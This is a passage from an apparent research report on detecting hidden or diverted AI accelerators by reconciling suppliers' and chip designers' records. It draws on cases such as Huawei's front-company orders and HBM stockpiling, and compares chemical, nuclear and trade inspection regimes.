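Research on nuclear accounting also favors annual totals. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to accounting software, describes a result by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech. They found that, for the same rate of false alarms, one balance over the whole period was the best way to detect a slow loss of unknown pattern. Splitting the period into shorter balances can lower the chance of detection, and so can splitting a plant into smaller areas. However, shorter balances help to locate a loss, and the result doesn't apply to sudden losses. An annual comparison would therefore make it easier to catch a designer that omitted a few percent of its chips every month, but a single large diverted batch might be more visible in a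 quarterly comparison.

### Independent and shared errors

Combining several comparisons reduces the slack only if their errors are independent. Suppose the HBM and CoWoS comparisons each have a standard error of σ, measured as a share of NVIDIA's production. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If each comparison alone would flag an omission of 18% or more, two comparisons with independent errors would together flag one of about 13% or more. If the errors had a correlation of one-half, the threshold would be 16%. If the errors were identical, the second comparison would add nothing.

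Epoch AI's HBM and CoWoS comparisons share some errors because both start from the same accelerator counts. If a count is 10% too high, the HBM and CoWoS demand estimated from it is too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of the 90% ranges for those counts span about a factor of two, and that the estimates are most reliable for NVIDIA and least reliable for Amazon.

Two estimates of supply can also agree because they share a mistake. Suppose SK Hynix sells $6 billion of HBM in a quarter, and Micron and Samsung sell $2 billion each. A research firm wrongly believes that Samsung sold $3 billion, so it calculates SK Hynix's share as 6/11 and Micron's as 2/11. An analyst who divides either company's revenue by its share gets a market of $11 billion, which is $1 billion too high. Epoch AI uses Counterpoint's shares with both companies' revenue, so its quarterly HBM estimates are open to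 this error.

The CoWoS checks have a similar weakness. The industry site SemiWiki estimated that AMD used 8% of CoWoS capacity and Google 13%, close to Epoch AI's results. But Epoch AI also relies on SemiWiki for its capacity figures, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a coding error that had set NVIDIA's prices too high and its accelerator count too low. The fix pushed the estimated number of Hoppers above the total NVIDIA had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it had been. Because Epoch AI used the disclosed total to adjust the prices, that total is no longer a fully independent check on them.

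Shared errors also affect the simulation. In the earlier version of its model, Epoch AI drew every uncertain value independently, so a price that is too high for one chip can offset a price that is too low for another. Epoch AI put memory at 63% of component spending in late 2025, or 60% to 67% if only the memory cost varied. That range implies that the HBM in an accelerator could cost from about 12% less to 19% more than the central estimate. Estimated demand exceeds supply if the cost is more than 11% above that estimate. If every accelerator's estimate were off by the same percentage, demand would exceed supply in roughly 10% to 20% of simulated results instead of 5%.

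Some shared errors cancel out, however. If an analyst overestimates accelerators' share of NVIDIA's inventory by five percentage points at both the start and end of fiscal 2026, the error applies only to the $11.3 billion increase in inventory and comes to about $0.6 billion. Independent errors of the same size at the two dates would typically combine to about $1.2 billion.

### The slack from each source

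The table below lists the main sources of slack. "Measured" means a published figure showed the error, "estimated" means analysts inferred it from partial evidence, and "assumed" means it comes from a range the modeler chose without direct data.

| Source | Example | Possible error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | TSMC's third quarter compared with NVIDIA's without correcting the dates | 9.5% | Measured |
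| Timing | Processor lag of 14 weeks instead of ten, at 20% growth a quarter | 6% | Assumed |
| Price | 3-nanometer wafers in 2025, Epoch AI against SemiAnalysis | 8% | Estimated |
| Price | HBM cost per accelerator | 12% too high to 19% too low | Estimated |
| Product mix | Blackwells in Epoch AI's sales model against NVIDIA's total | 15% | Measured |
| Product mix | Epoch AI's revised mix of Google accelerators | 5% in number, 36% in computing power | Estimated |
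| Inventory | Accelerators' share of NVIDIA's inventory, 70% to 80% | 7% either way | Assumed |
| Inventory | Share of unfinished accelerators that have reached packaging, 55% to 82% | 12% fewer to 22% more units | Assumed |
| Yield | Working CoWoS-S packages, 95% to 99% | 4% | Estimated |
| Scope | TSMC's share of advanced wafer capacity, 85% to 95% | 6% | Assumed |
| Scope | Broadcom's CoWoS wafers counted as Google's, 2025 | 19% | Estimated |
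| Scope | TSMC's sales to client A that accelerators don't explain | 52% | Estimated |

Only two rows are measured, because companies rarely publish a number that can expose an error. An analyst can remove the first error by correcting the dates, but the Blackwell error became apparent only because Jensen Huang disclosed a total. The Google row matters for an agreement that limits computing power rather than the number of chips. When Epoch AI changed its view of which generations Google was buying, its estimate of the number of accelerators barely changed, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by more than a third.

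These percentages apply to different comparisons, so adding them up would be meaningless, but the errors within a single comparison can be combined. The next table gives a rough combined error for HBM in 2025, treating each amount as one standard error.

| Source | How the amount was calculated | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 9% of the four designers' HBM use, from the cost range above | $2.8 billion |
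| Timing | Four extra weeks of lag, at 20% growth a quarter | $1.8 billion |
| Product mix | HBM for the 460,000 Blackwells missing from the sales model | $1.7 billion |
| Scope | Goldman Sachs's market total against Micron's | $1.0 billion |
| Yield | Half the effect of 99% packaging yield instead of 95% | $0.7 billion |
| Inventory | Half the range for HBM in NVIDIA's raw materials | $0.6 billion |

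If the errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about $4.0 billion. If they all point the same way, the total is their sum, $8.6 billion. The independent total is slightly larger than the $3.5 billion residual and nearly twice the $2.1 billion implied by Epoch AI's simulation, partly because it does not account for errors that cancel between chips. With a standard error of $4.0 billion, only an omission equal to at least a third of NVIDIA's HBM use would trigger an alarm at k = 2.

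An analyst relying on public HBM figures could therefore expect to detect an omission only if NVIDIA left out roughly 18% to 33% of its accelerators. Uncertainty about price is the largest single source of error. If the memory makers' invoices removed it, the independent total would fall to $2.8 billion.

### Converting a dollar gap into chips

The number of chips that a dollar gap represents depends on where in the supply chain the gap occurs. Nvidia's figures for its Ohio campus imply revenue of $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. At that rate, a $1.75 billion gap in Nvidia's sales would represent about 13,000 to 17,500 GPUs.

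The same amount is also 5% of the HBM market, where it would buy memory for far more accelerators.

| Where $1.75 billion is missing | Value per accelerator | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of complete systems, at the Ohio rate | $100,000 to $133,000 | 13,000 to 17,500 |
| NVIDIA's compute revenue from GB300s | $38,000 to $49,000 | 36,000 to 46,000 |
| Finished B200s in inventory, at production cost | About $6,000 | 290,000 |
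| HBM for B300s, at $15 a gigabyte | $4,320 | 405,000 |

Dividing a gap in HBM purchases by the price of a complete system would underestimate the number of accelerators by a factor of 23 to 31. Dividing a gap in system sales by the price of an accelerator's HBM would turn a modest gap into hundreds of thousands of missing chips. Even the correct row gives only an upper limit for HBM, because some of the missing memory may still be in storage or have gone into failed packages.

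## Testing the method on known cases of hidden or diverted chips

Public HBM figures could reveal an omission of 18% to 33% of NVIDIA's accelerators, but only if the hidden chips leave a gap in somebody's accounts. Often they don't, because a buyer and a seller can both record the same false customer, and a company that makes chips for itself has no seller whose accounts could differ from its own.

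### How accounts treat hidden chips

| What the companies do | Do their records disagree? | Where evidence might remain |
|---|---|---|
| One side leaves out the sale | Yes | The other side's accounts |
| Both sides leave out the sale | No | The seller's spending on materials, which is too high for its reported sales |
| Both record a false buyer or product | No | The named buyer, which has no products or data center to match its purchases |
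| The maker reports working chips as scrap | No | Test records and the stock of failed chips |
| One company makes and uses the chips | There is nothing to compare | Its suppliers of equipment and materials |

Two companies that agree to leave out a sale still have to hide its cost. Suppose the invented foundry and chip designer both omit 200 of their 1,000 processors. The foundry's reported revenue falls from $2.0 million to $1.6 million, but it spent $0.9 million making all 1,000, so its gross margin drops from 55% to 44%. It could avoid the drop by reporting the 200 as unsold stock, but anyone who counted the stock would find them missing.

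A false buyer is easier to arrange because nobody has to falsify an amount. The seller has been paid, the named buyer has an invoice for the same sum, and both can pass an audit. Most known cases involve a false buyer.

### The unexplained HBM of late 2024

In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not match about 36% of the world's HBM, worth $2.65 billion, to any of the four chip designers it tracks. The memory makers had recorded the sales, but many of the buyers published nothing about them. The unmatched share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

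US export controls explain much of this. On December 2, 2024, the US government announced limits on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China and gave suppliers until December 31 to comply fully. The plan had leaked in August, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, so Chinese companies had months to stock up legally. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million HBM stacks in December alone.

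Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or half to nearly two-thirds of the residual. It assumes each stack held 16 gigabytes, because Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has 64 gigabytes in four stacks. If each held 24 gigabytes, the stacks would have been worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, nearly the whole residual.

An analyst with only the quarterly figures would have struggled to spot the stockpiling. The four designers used 64% to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, so about a third was already unmatched before the rush began.

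| Quarter | HBM market | HBM with no tracked buyer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | $2.5 billion | $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion | 32% to 36% |
| Second, 2024 | $3.5 billion | $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion | 32% to 36% |
| Third, 2024 | $4.9 billion | $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion | 32% to 36% |
| Fourth, 2024 | $7.5 billion | $2.65 billion | About 36% |
| First, 2025 | $6.5 billion | $0.94 billion | 15% |

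The unmatched amount rose by about $1 billion in the fourth quarter, but the share rose by four percentage points at most. That is less than the standard error of the 2025 HBM comparison, which was 6% to 11% of the market and is probably larger for a single quarter. An alarm set at two standard errors would have gone off in every quarter of 2024. This would have been correct, because buyers outside the four designers were taking a third of the supply, but it would not have distinguished December from the rest of the year.

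The drop afterwards reveals more. Between the two quarters the market shrank by 13%, while the four designers' use grew by about 15%, from $4.85 billion to $5.56 billion. A large buyer had evidently left the market. Anyone who knew the date of the export controls could have guessed that the buyer was Chinese, but no one could have identified Huawei from the HBM figures, or used them to tell a stockpile from accelerators already in use.

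Even the $2.65 billion depended on outside information, because Epoch AI's estimate of the market relies on Counterpoint's market shares. If Counterpoint had not known about Samsung's December sales, the estimated market and residual would both have been smaller.

The estimate also requires the next quarter's sales, which NVIDIA did not publish in full until May 2025, five months after the memory reached China. Without NVIDIA's disclosure of the H20 write-down, the residual would also have included the memory in roughly 300,000 H20 chips.

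Another HBM case showed up more clearly in one company's revenue. The new controls covered HBM sold by itself, but a supplier could still ship it inside a chip slow enough to export. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes how CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, supplied memory to the chip designer Faraday. Faraday had it packaged beside a cheap processor and shipped the result to China, where buyers could remove the memory and reuse it.

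Every company in that chain could have recorded its sales at the right price. But CoAsia's revenue rose sharply just after the controls took effect, and Patel and colleagues report that it returned to normal after they exposed the scheme. The jump was noticeable because CoAsia is a small company, whereas the same sales would have barely changed Samsung's total.

### TSMC's sales to Huawei's front companies

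After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced processes in 2020, Huawei obtained Ascend processors from TSMC by ordering through other companies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of them and that Huawei had them all. An unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million.

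CSIS repeats the lower figure in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* and *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, but neither adds independent evidence. The penalty is less certain than the sales. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC was being fined $1 billion, but they cite no official order, so the fine is best treated as reported rather than established.

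They also estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers through another company, Sophgo. CSIS estimates that about 80 Ascend processors fit on a wafer, which allows a rough check on the two counts.

| Processors obtained | Wafer price if every processor worked | Wafer price if 70% worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| 2.9 million | $13,800 | $9,700 |

The $20,000 price is implausible, since Epoch AI assumes only $17,500 for TSMC's newer 5-nanometer wafers. The other three prices are possible, so $500 million is consistent with either count. An inspector with TSMC's invoices would know the number of wafers.

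There is no sign that TSMC left these sales out of its revenue. It made the wafers and delivered them to a paying customer, so its books and Sophgo's could match exactly. The sales would also have been invisible to outsiders, because they came to about 0.6% of TSMC's 2024 revenue of roughly $90 billion, far below the 10% disclosure threshold.

The component comparisons would have been little better at detecting the diversion. Epoch AI's wafer estimates cover only the 3- and 5-nanometer processes, which TSMC didn't use for the Ascend processors. TSMC shipped the processors to China, and Huawei's suppliers packaged them without using TSMC's CoWoS lines. Of the three components, the diversion could have shown up only in HBM.

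The HBM estimates fit the processor estimates. Patel and colleagues calculate that 2.9 million processors were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one processor each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two. At four HBM stacks per 910B and eight per 910C, they would need 11.6 million stacks before packaging losses, and China had obtained about 13 million. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so they may share errors, but the match suggests how an inspector could connect two unexplained purchases to one hidden product.

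The US government, the research firm TechInsights and others obtained 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues report that every one contained TSMC processors, confirming where the processors had gone.

The balancing rule could have exposed the scheme one step further along the chain, at Sophgo. If Sophgo bought 2 million processors, it should have been able to account for 2 million in stock, in scrap or in products it had sold. An inspector who could see only TSMC's side would have had no reason to ask where they went. It therefore matters how well the foundry knows its customers, and in January 2025 the US government restricted advanced chip production to an approved list of customers. Enforcement is still in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called on the government to make chipmakers vet their customers. CSIS warns that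 an approved designer could be tempted to order chips for Huawei.

### Smuggled accelerators

Smugglers usually buy accelerators that the chip designer has already sold and recorded. Grunewald and Fist, of the US think tank Center for a New American Security, gave a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 or H200 cost $25,000 to $32,000 that year. At those prices, the smuggled chips would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, or about 4% of NVIDIA's compute revenue for fiscal 2025.

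NVIDIA's accounts include its revenue from the smuggled chips, so a production declaration based on those accounts would count them. Smuggling falsifies the record of where the chips are or who finally owns them, so it would make a declaration of installed chips inaccurate, but not a declaration of chips made.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely, partly because some mix legal and illegal sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that more than 1 million deliberately weakened NVIDIA chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's own earlier report, which found almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the weakened A800 and H800 were legal. The earlier report also put legal H20 shipments in 2024 alone at about 1 million. It cites an investigation by The Information that found at least eight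 smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. At $28,000 a chip, eight $100 million deals would cover about 29,000 chips.

A more recent count conflicts with NVIDIA's accounts. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that NVIDIA shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, or about 339,000 a quarter. NVIDIA's revenue from Hopper chips shipped to China was less than $0.9 billion in the July 2026 quarter. That is under $2,700 for each of the 339,000 accelerators, less than it costs to make an H200.

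The two figures cannot both describe Hopper chips sold directly to China at normal prices. IDC may have counted cheaper models, chips from resellers' older stock, or chips that NVIDIA had sold to customers in other countries. The periods also differ by about a month. Smuggling could account for part of the difference, and a mismatch like this would justify asking IDC for its list of models and NVIDIA for its sales by destination.

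The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025, it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, NVIDIA stopped selling to the company, and American agents visited Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement does not say that Megaspeed committed a crime.

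The investigators used NVIDIA's sales records to follow up an existing suspicion. They asked for records of indirect sales because NVIDIA's books might list a reseller or server builder as the customer. Even with a complete list of sales, they could learn only how many accelerators Megaspeed should have, so they also had to visit.

### What Chinese chipmakers publish

Accelerators made in China are harder to trace because the suppliers publish less and Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, publishes no count of its accelerators. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, and CXMT, China's main memory maker, are both listed companies.

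| Company | Published figures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Third-quarter 2026 revenue of $3.19 billion; wafers sold, capacity, and revenue by use, wafer size and region | Revenue by manufacturing process |
| CXMT | Third-quarter 2026 revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion); a prospectus from its July 2026 listing | HBM revenue |
| Cambricon | 127,673 chips made and 117,436 sold in 2025 | A split between accelerators and smaller chips |

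SMIC's revenue categories are too broad to isolate accelerators. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026) lists its wafer revenue by category: consumer electronics (40.6%), industry and cars (19.3%), computers and tablets (18.3%), smartphones (14.3%), and connected devices and wearables (7.5%). These add up to 100%, so any Ascend processors must be counted under an unrelated name. SMIC did report strong AI-related demand, but *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) quotes its co-chief executive describing this as demand for power-management and similar supporting chips, specialty memory and controllers.

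SMIC's total wafer volume is no more helpful. The company can make the equivalent of 1.117 million 8-inch wafers a month, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). CSIS put its 7-nanometer output at 20,000 12-inch wafers a month in early 2025, and Patel and colleagues expected its advanced capacity to reach 60,000 in 2026. In 8-inch equivalents, these are 45,000 and 135,000 wafers, or 4% and 12% of SMIC's capacity. SMIC's wafer sales grew by 5.7% in the third quarter alone, so a large change in Ascend production could look like ordinary growth.

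CXMT's accounts are more useful because they set an upper limit on Chinese HBM production. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) compares the company's listing documents with its own model of CXMT's factories. The prospectus does not mention HBM, and about 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory. Wang, Xie and Patel estimate that only 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month were for HBM at the end of that year.

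If HBM made up 1% of CXMT's 2025 revenue of $8.6 billion, CXMT sold $86 million of it, or 5.7 million to 7.2 million gigabytes at $12 to $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon, a Beijing designer whose chips SMIC makes, sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators in 2025. Each has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so together they needed 8.8 million gigabytes, more than CXMT appears to have sold, based on its accounts. If HBM made up 1.5% of revenue, CXMT could have supplied Cambricon but would have had nothing left for Huawei. Published accounts are therefore enough to suggest that Chinese designers still depended on foreign memory in 2025.

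That ceiling will soon be out of date. *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼* (陳, 2026) reported that in October 2026 CXMT planned to start volume production of HBM3E within two months. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use about 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026. Because ordinary memory has become so expensive, HBM could grow several times over and still be a small part of CXMT's revenue.

Cambricon is one of the few accelerator makers that publish unit counts, so the balancing rule can be applied to it directly. In 2025 it made 10,237 more chips than it sold, so its stock should have grown by that number, less any scrap. The growth rates in its annual report imply that in 2024 it made about 25,000 chips and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI takes the 25,000 to be Siyuan 590s and the other 14,000 to be small chips for devices. But both totals cover all of Cambricon's products, so the company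 may have sold 14,000 chips from stock, including some accelerators. However, outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s shipped in 2024 support Epoch AI's figure of 25,000.

Epoch AI also checked that total of 25,000 chips against one buyer's purchases. Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79.1% of its 2024 revenue. According to separate reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80% of the total. The match supports the estimate, but it assumes that ByteDance paid about the same price per chip as other customers, and Epoch AI suspects that it received a steep discount.

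### How many accelerators Huawei makes

Without figures from Huawei, outsiders have to rely on analysts and officials. Epoch AI collected estimates from SemiAnalysis, the research firm Bernstein, the Chinese news site 36kr, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 507,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 |
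| 36kr | 400,000 (910B only) | None |
| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | None |
| Bloomberg | None | 300,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | None | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's conclusion | 450,000 | 800,000 |

The highest estimate for 2025 is four times the lowest. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only accelerators made entirely in China, which would exclude those with TSMC processors or Korean memory. If so, both figures could be right. The unit also matters, because SemiAnalysis's 805,000 accelerators contain almost 1.5 million processors.

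SMIC's capacity does not settle the question. CSIS reports that only about 16 of the 80 Ascend processors on a wafer (20%) worked fully, and that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At those rates, 20,000 wafers a month could yield 1.4 million 910Cs a year. That is well above every estimate for 2025, but SMIC also uses the same process for phone chips.

HBM supply gives a tighter limit on Huawei's chip output, and Patel and colleagues used it to forecast a sharp fall in 2026. They expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Yet IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, about twice the forecast for the whole year.

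The balancing rule can test whether the memory already in China could explain IDC's count. The table relies on SemiAnalysis's figures for Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 and on the assumption that all the accelerators shipped in 2026 were 910Cs.

| HBM stacks | No packaging losses | 25% of packages fail |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stacks obtained | 13.0 million | 13.0 million |
| Used in 2024 and 2025 | 8.0 million | 10.7 million |
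| Left for 2026 | 5.0 million | 2.3 million |
| Half of CXMT's forecast output for 2026 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Available in the first half of 2026 | 6.0 million | 3.3 million |
| Needed for 572,000 910Cs | 4.6 million | 6.1 million |

Huawei had enough memory if there were no losses, but at CSIS's loss rate it was 2.8 million stacks short. The shortfall could mean that CXMT made more HBM than expected or that foreign HBM was still arriving. Wang and colleagues believe that some Chinese companies were still obtaining it through third countries. But there would be no shortfall if all the accelerators were 910Bs, which would need only 3.1 million stacks. Newer Ascend models may also use different memory, and other Chinese designers took some of the 13 million stacks. An inspector would need to know Huawei's packaging yield and its mix of models before treating the shortfall as evidence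 of smuggling.

### Companies that make chips for themselves

Huawei may not need SMIC for much longer, because it is building its own factories and wants to make processors, memory and packaging itself. If it succeeds, there will be no sale between a foundry and a designer to compare. The same would be true of Terafab, the plant Elon Musk has proposed to make chips for his own companies. A company that used all the chips it made would report no revenue from them and would combine their cost with its other spending on factories and data centers.

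Outsiders could still look at what the factory buys. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that these machines are much easier to track than chips because they are heavy, made in small lots, and hard to move and maintain. But Huawei buys through a network of shell companies, so its name may not appear on an equipment maker's customer list. Equipment also determines only how much a factory could make, and the same machines can produce phone chips instead of AI chips.

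Purchases of blank wafers are a closer guide to actual output, but a factory can still hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. Suppose a factory buys 240,000 wafers a year, each with space for 80 processors. If 25% of the processors work, it makes 4.8 million usable ones. If it reports a yield of 20%, it can declare 3.84 million and hide the other 960,000, and its wafer purchases will still match the false declaration. A 20% yield would not look suspicious, because CSIS reported that figure for SMIC.

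That factory's hidden processors would need HBM too, so its memory purchases would expose it if the supplier kept honest accounts. If the factory made its own memory, this check would also be lost, and inspectors would have to count the working and failed chips inside the plant.

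## How other inspection systems compare buyers' and sellers' records and follow up mismatches

An AI agreement could require the buyer and the seller each to report every sale, so that inspectors could compare the two reports instead of inferring sales from published accounts. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have made such comparisons for decades, and they have found that even honest reports often disagree.

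### Chemical imports and exports

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The treaty lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, which have few other uses. Schedules 2 and 3 include chemicals that industry trades in bulk, about 579,000 tonnes of them in 2023.

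Each member state of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) declares once a year how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it exported to and imported from every other country. The OPCW then compares the exporter's total with the importer's. It records a discrepancy if the totals differ by more than a threshold, or if only one state declares a transfer above that threshold. The threshold ranges from 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3.

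The 2019 figures below come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the later figures come from the OPCW's annual reports (2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025).

| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2021 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
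| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

According to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017), the most common causes of the 2015 discrepancies were differences in countries' reporting rules and in how they collected data. Concealment therefore does not seem to be the usual reason. But this evidence comes from the states themselves, and a state hiding a shipment would presumably give the same explanations.

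The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists specific causes of transfer discrepancies. The last column of the table describes how each might arise with chips.

| Cause | Chemical example | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Different units | One state declares kilograms and the other tonnes | One company counts packages and the other the processors inside them |
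| Wrong product | A state declares 20 tonnes under the name of a similar chemical | A designer records accelerators as gaming chips |
| Year-end shipment | Goods leave in December and arrive in January | Servers are in transit on the cut-off date |
| Different national limits | One state counts mixtures with more than 10% of the chemical, the other only those above 30% | Two countries define an AI chip by different performance limits |
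| Goods in transit | The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | The seller names a distributor instead of the final buyer |
| Bundled goods | The exporter declares a mixture and the importer declares its two ingredients | The seller reports racks and the buyer reports accelerators and server processors |

A single shipment can produce several discrepancies. Goods that cross a border at New Year create a discrepancy in each of the two years. In the OPCW's example of a bundled product, 58 tonnes of a mixture create three discrepancies, one for the mixture and one for each of its two ingredients. The table of discrepancies by year therefore overstates the number of separate problems.

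A discrepancy can also disappear without a full explanation. In another of the OPCW's examples, the exporter declares 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the importer declares 20. The exporter finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical and lowers its figure to 35. The remaining 15-tonne gap is below the threshold, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy.

The treaty's members have tried to remove the causes of mismatches. They agreed in 2008 that "import" in these declarations means the physical movement of goods into a country, according to a WTO publication. OPCW (2018) describes a project with the World Customs Organization that created new customs codes for the 33 most traded chemicals. Seven of them, including the poison gas phosgene, had previously shared one code. The new codes took effect in January 2017 but were evidently not enough on their own, since 71%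 of the larger transfers in 2019 still had a discrepancy.

Records of Schedule 1 chemicals match much better. Of the 29 transfers in 2023, 28 appeared in both states' declarations. The quantities are tiny (the 13 transfers in 2016 totaled 28 grams), and both states must notify the OPCW of each shipment in advance. In 2020 only 15 of 19 transfers appeared in both annual declarations, but both states had already notified the OPCW of the other four. Reporting each shipment separately probably explains much of the difference, since a missing shipment is easier to identify than an error in an annual total.

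### Nuclear shipments and receipts

The IAEA compares reports of individual nuclear shipments, a process called transit matching. Gilligan, Snow and colleagues (2016) report in *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* that the agency received records of about 500,000 transfers a year. Its software automatically matched about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries. Staff had to examine the rest by hand, though not all of them were discrepancies.

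Domestic transfers probably match more often because one national authority handles both reports. It can give both companies the same codes and correct errors before the IAEA sees them. When a shipment crosses a border, the reports come from two authorities. Most states must report their transfers, but as *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014) notes, nuclear-weapon states report voluntarily. Gilligan and colleagues found that senders sometimes reported transfers that the receivers left out.

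Their most useful recommendation is that the receiver should first repeat the sender's batch name and declared weight, then file a correction if its own measurement differs. The software can then confirm that both reports describe the same shipment before anyone compares the amounts. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015) examines linking batch names to the numbers on containers. Serial numbers on accelerators could be used in the same way.

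American rules also require the sender to report by the end of the next working day and the receiver to report within 10 days of arrival, according to CustomsMobile's *Inventory change reports*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the report to identify both the sender and the receiver.

Even a perfect form would leave some mismatches if everyone reported honestly. At a workshop held by Gilligan and colleagues, officials discussed a ship that broke down and returned to port after its country had reported the export. The report was accurate when filed, but no receipt would match it. A customer returning a server before accepting it would cause the same problem.

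### Oil payments and customs records

Similar comparisons are also used against corruption and tax evasion. More than 50 countries take part in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which covers oil, gas and mining. In its standard procedure, companies report the taxes and royalties they paid, government agencies report what they received, and an independent administrator compares the two and asks about differences. A national committee of officials, companies and campaigners decides in advance which payments are large enough to include.

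Critics point out that the payments can match even when the deal behind them is corrupt. If an official sells a mining license too cheaply, the company and the treasury record the same low price. Comparing records of chip sales would have the same weakness if both companies recorded a false buyer. EITI reports can also be two years out of date, and the initiative now lets countries with reliable public records skip the full comparison.

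The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei learned from mismatches in trade records without having to explain each one. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), they compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Importers had a reason to mislead Chinese customs because they owed tax on what they declared. The gap between the two records grew by about 3% for each additional percentage point of tax. It was also larger when a similar product had a lower tax rate, which suggests that importers relabeled goods as well as undervalued them.

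The link with tax rates makes the result convincing, because shipping costs and late paperwork should affect high-tax and low-tax products about equally. A gap between buyers' and sellers' records is much weaker evidence on its own. For example, in 2016 the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, compared trade records and reported very large undeclared gold exports from South Africa. Critics replied that South Africa had recorded much of its gold without naming the destination country, so the buyers' records had no matching export entries.

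Inspectors could adapt Fisman and Wei's method by using chips the agreement does not cover as a comparison. If a foundry's and a designer's records matched closely for gaming chips but not for accelerators, ordinary accounting differences would be unlikely to explain the mismatch. If the designer had relabeled accelerators as gaming chips, it would also report more gaming chips than the foundry had made for it.

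### How much one mismatch reveals

The value of a mismatch depends on how often honest companies produce one. Let c be the share of companies that cheat and m the share of honest companies whose records don't match. If cheating always causes a mismatch, then:

chance that a mismatch means cheating = c ÷ (c + (1 − c) × m)

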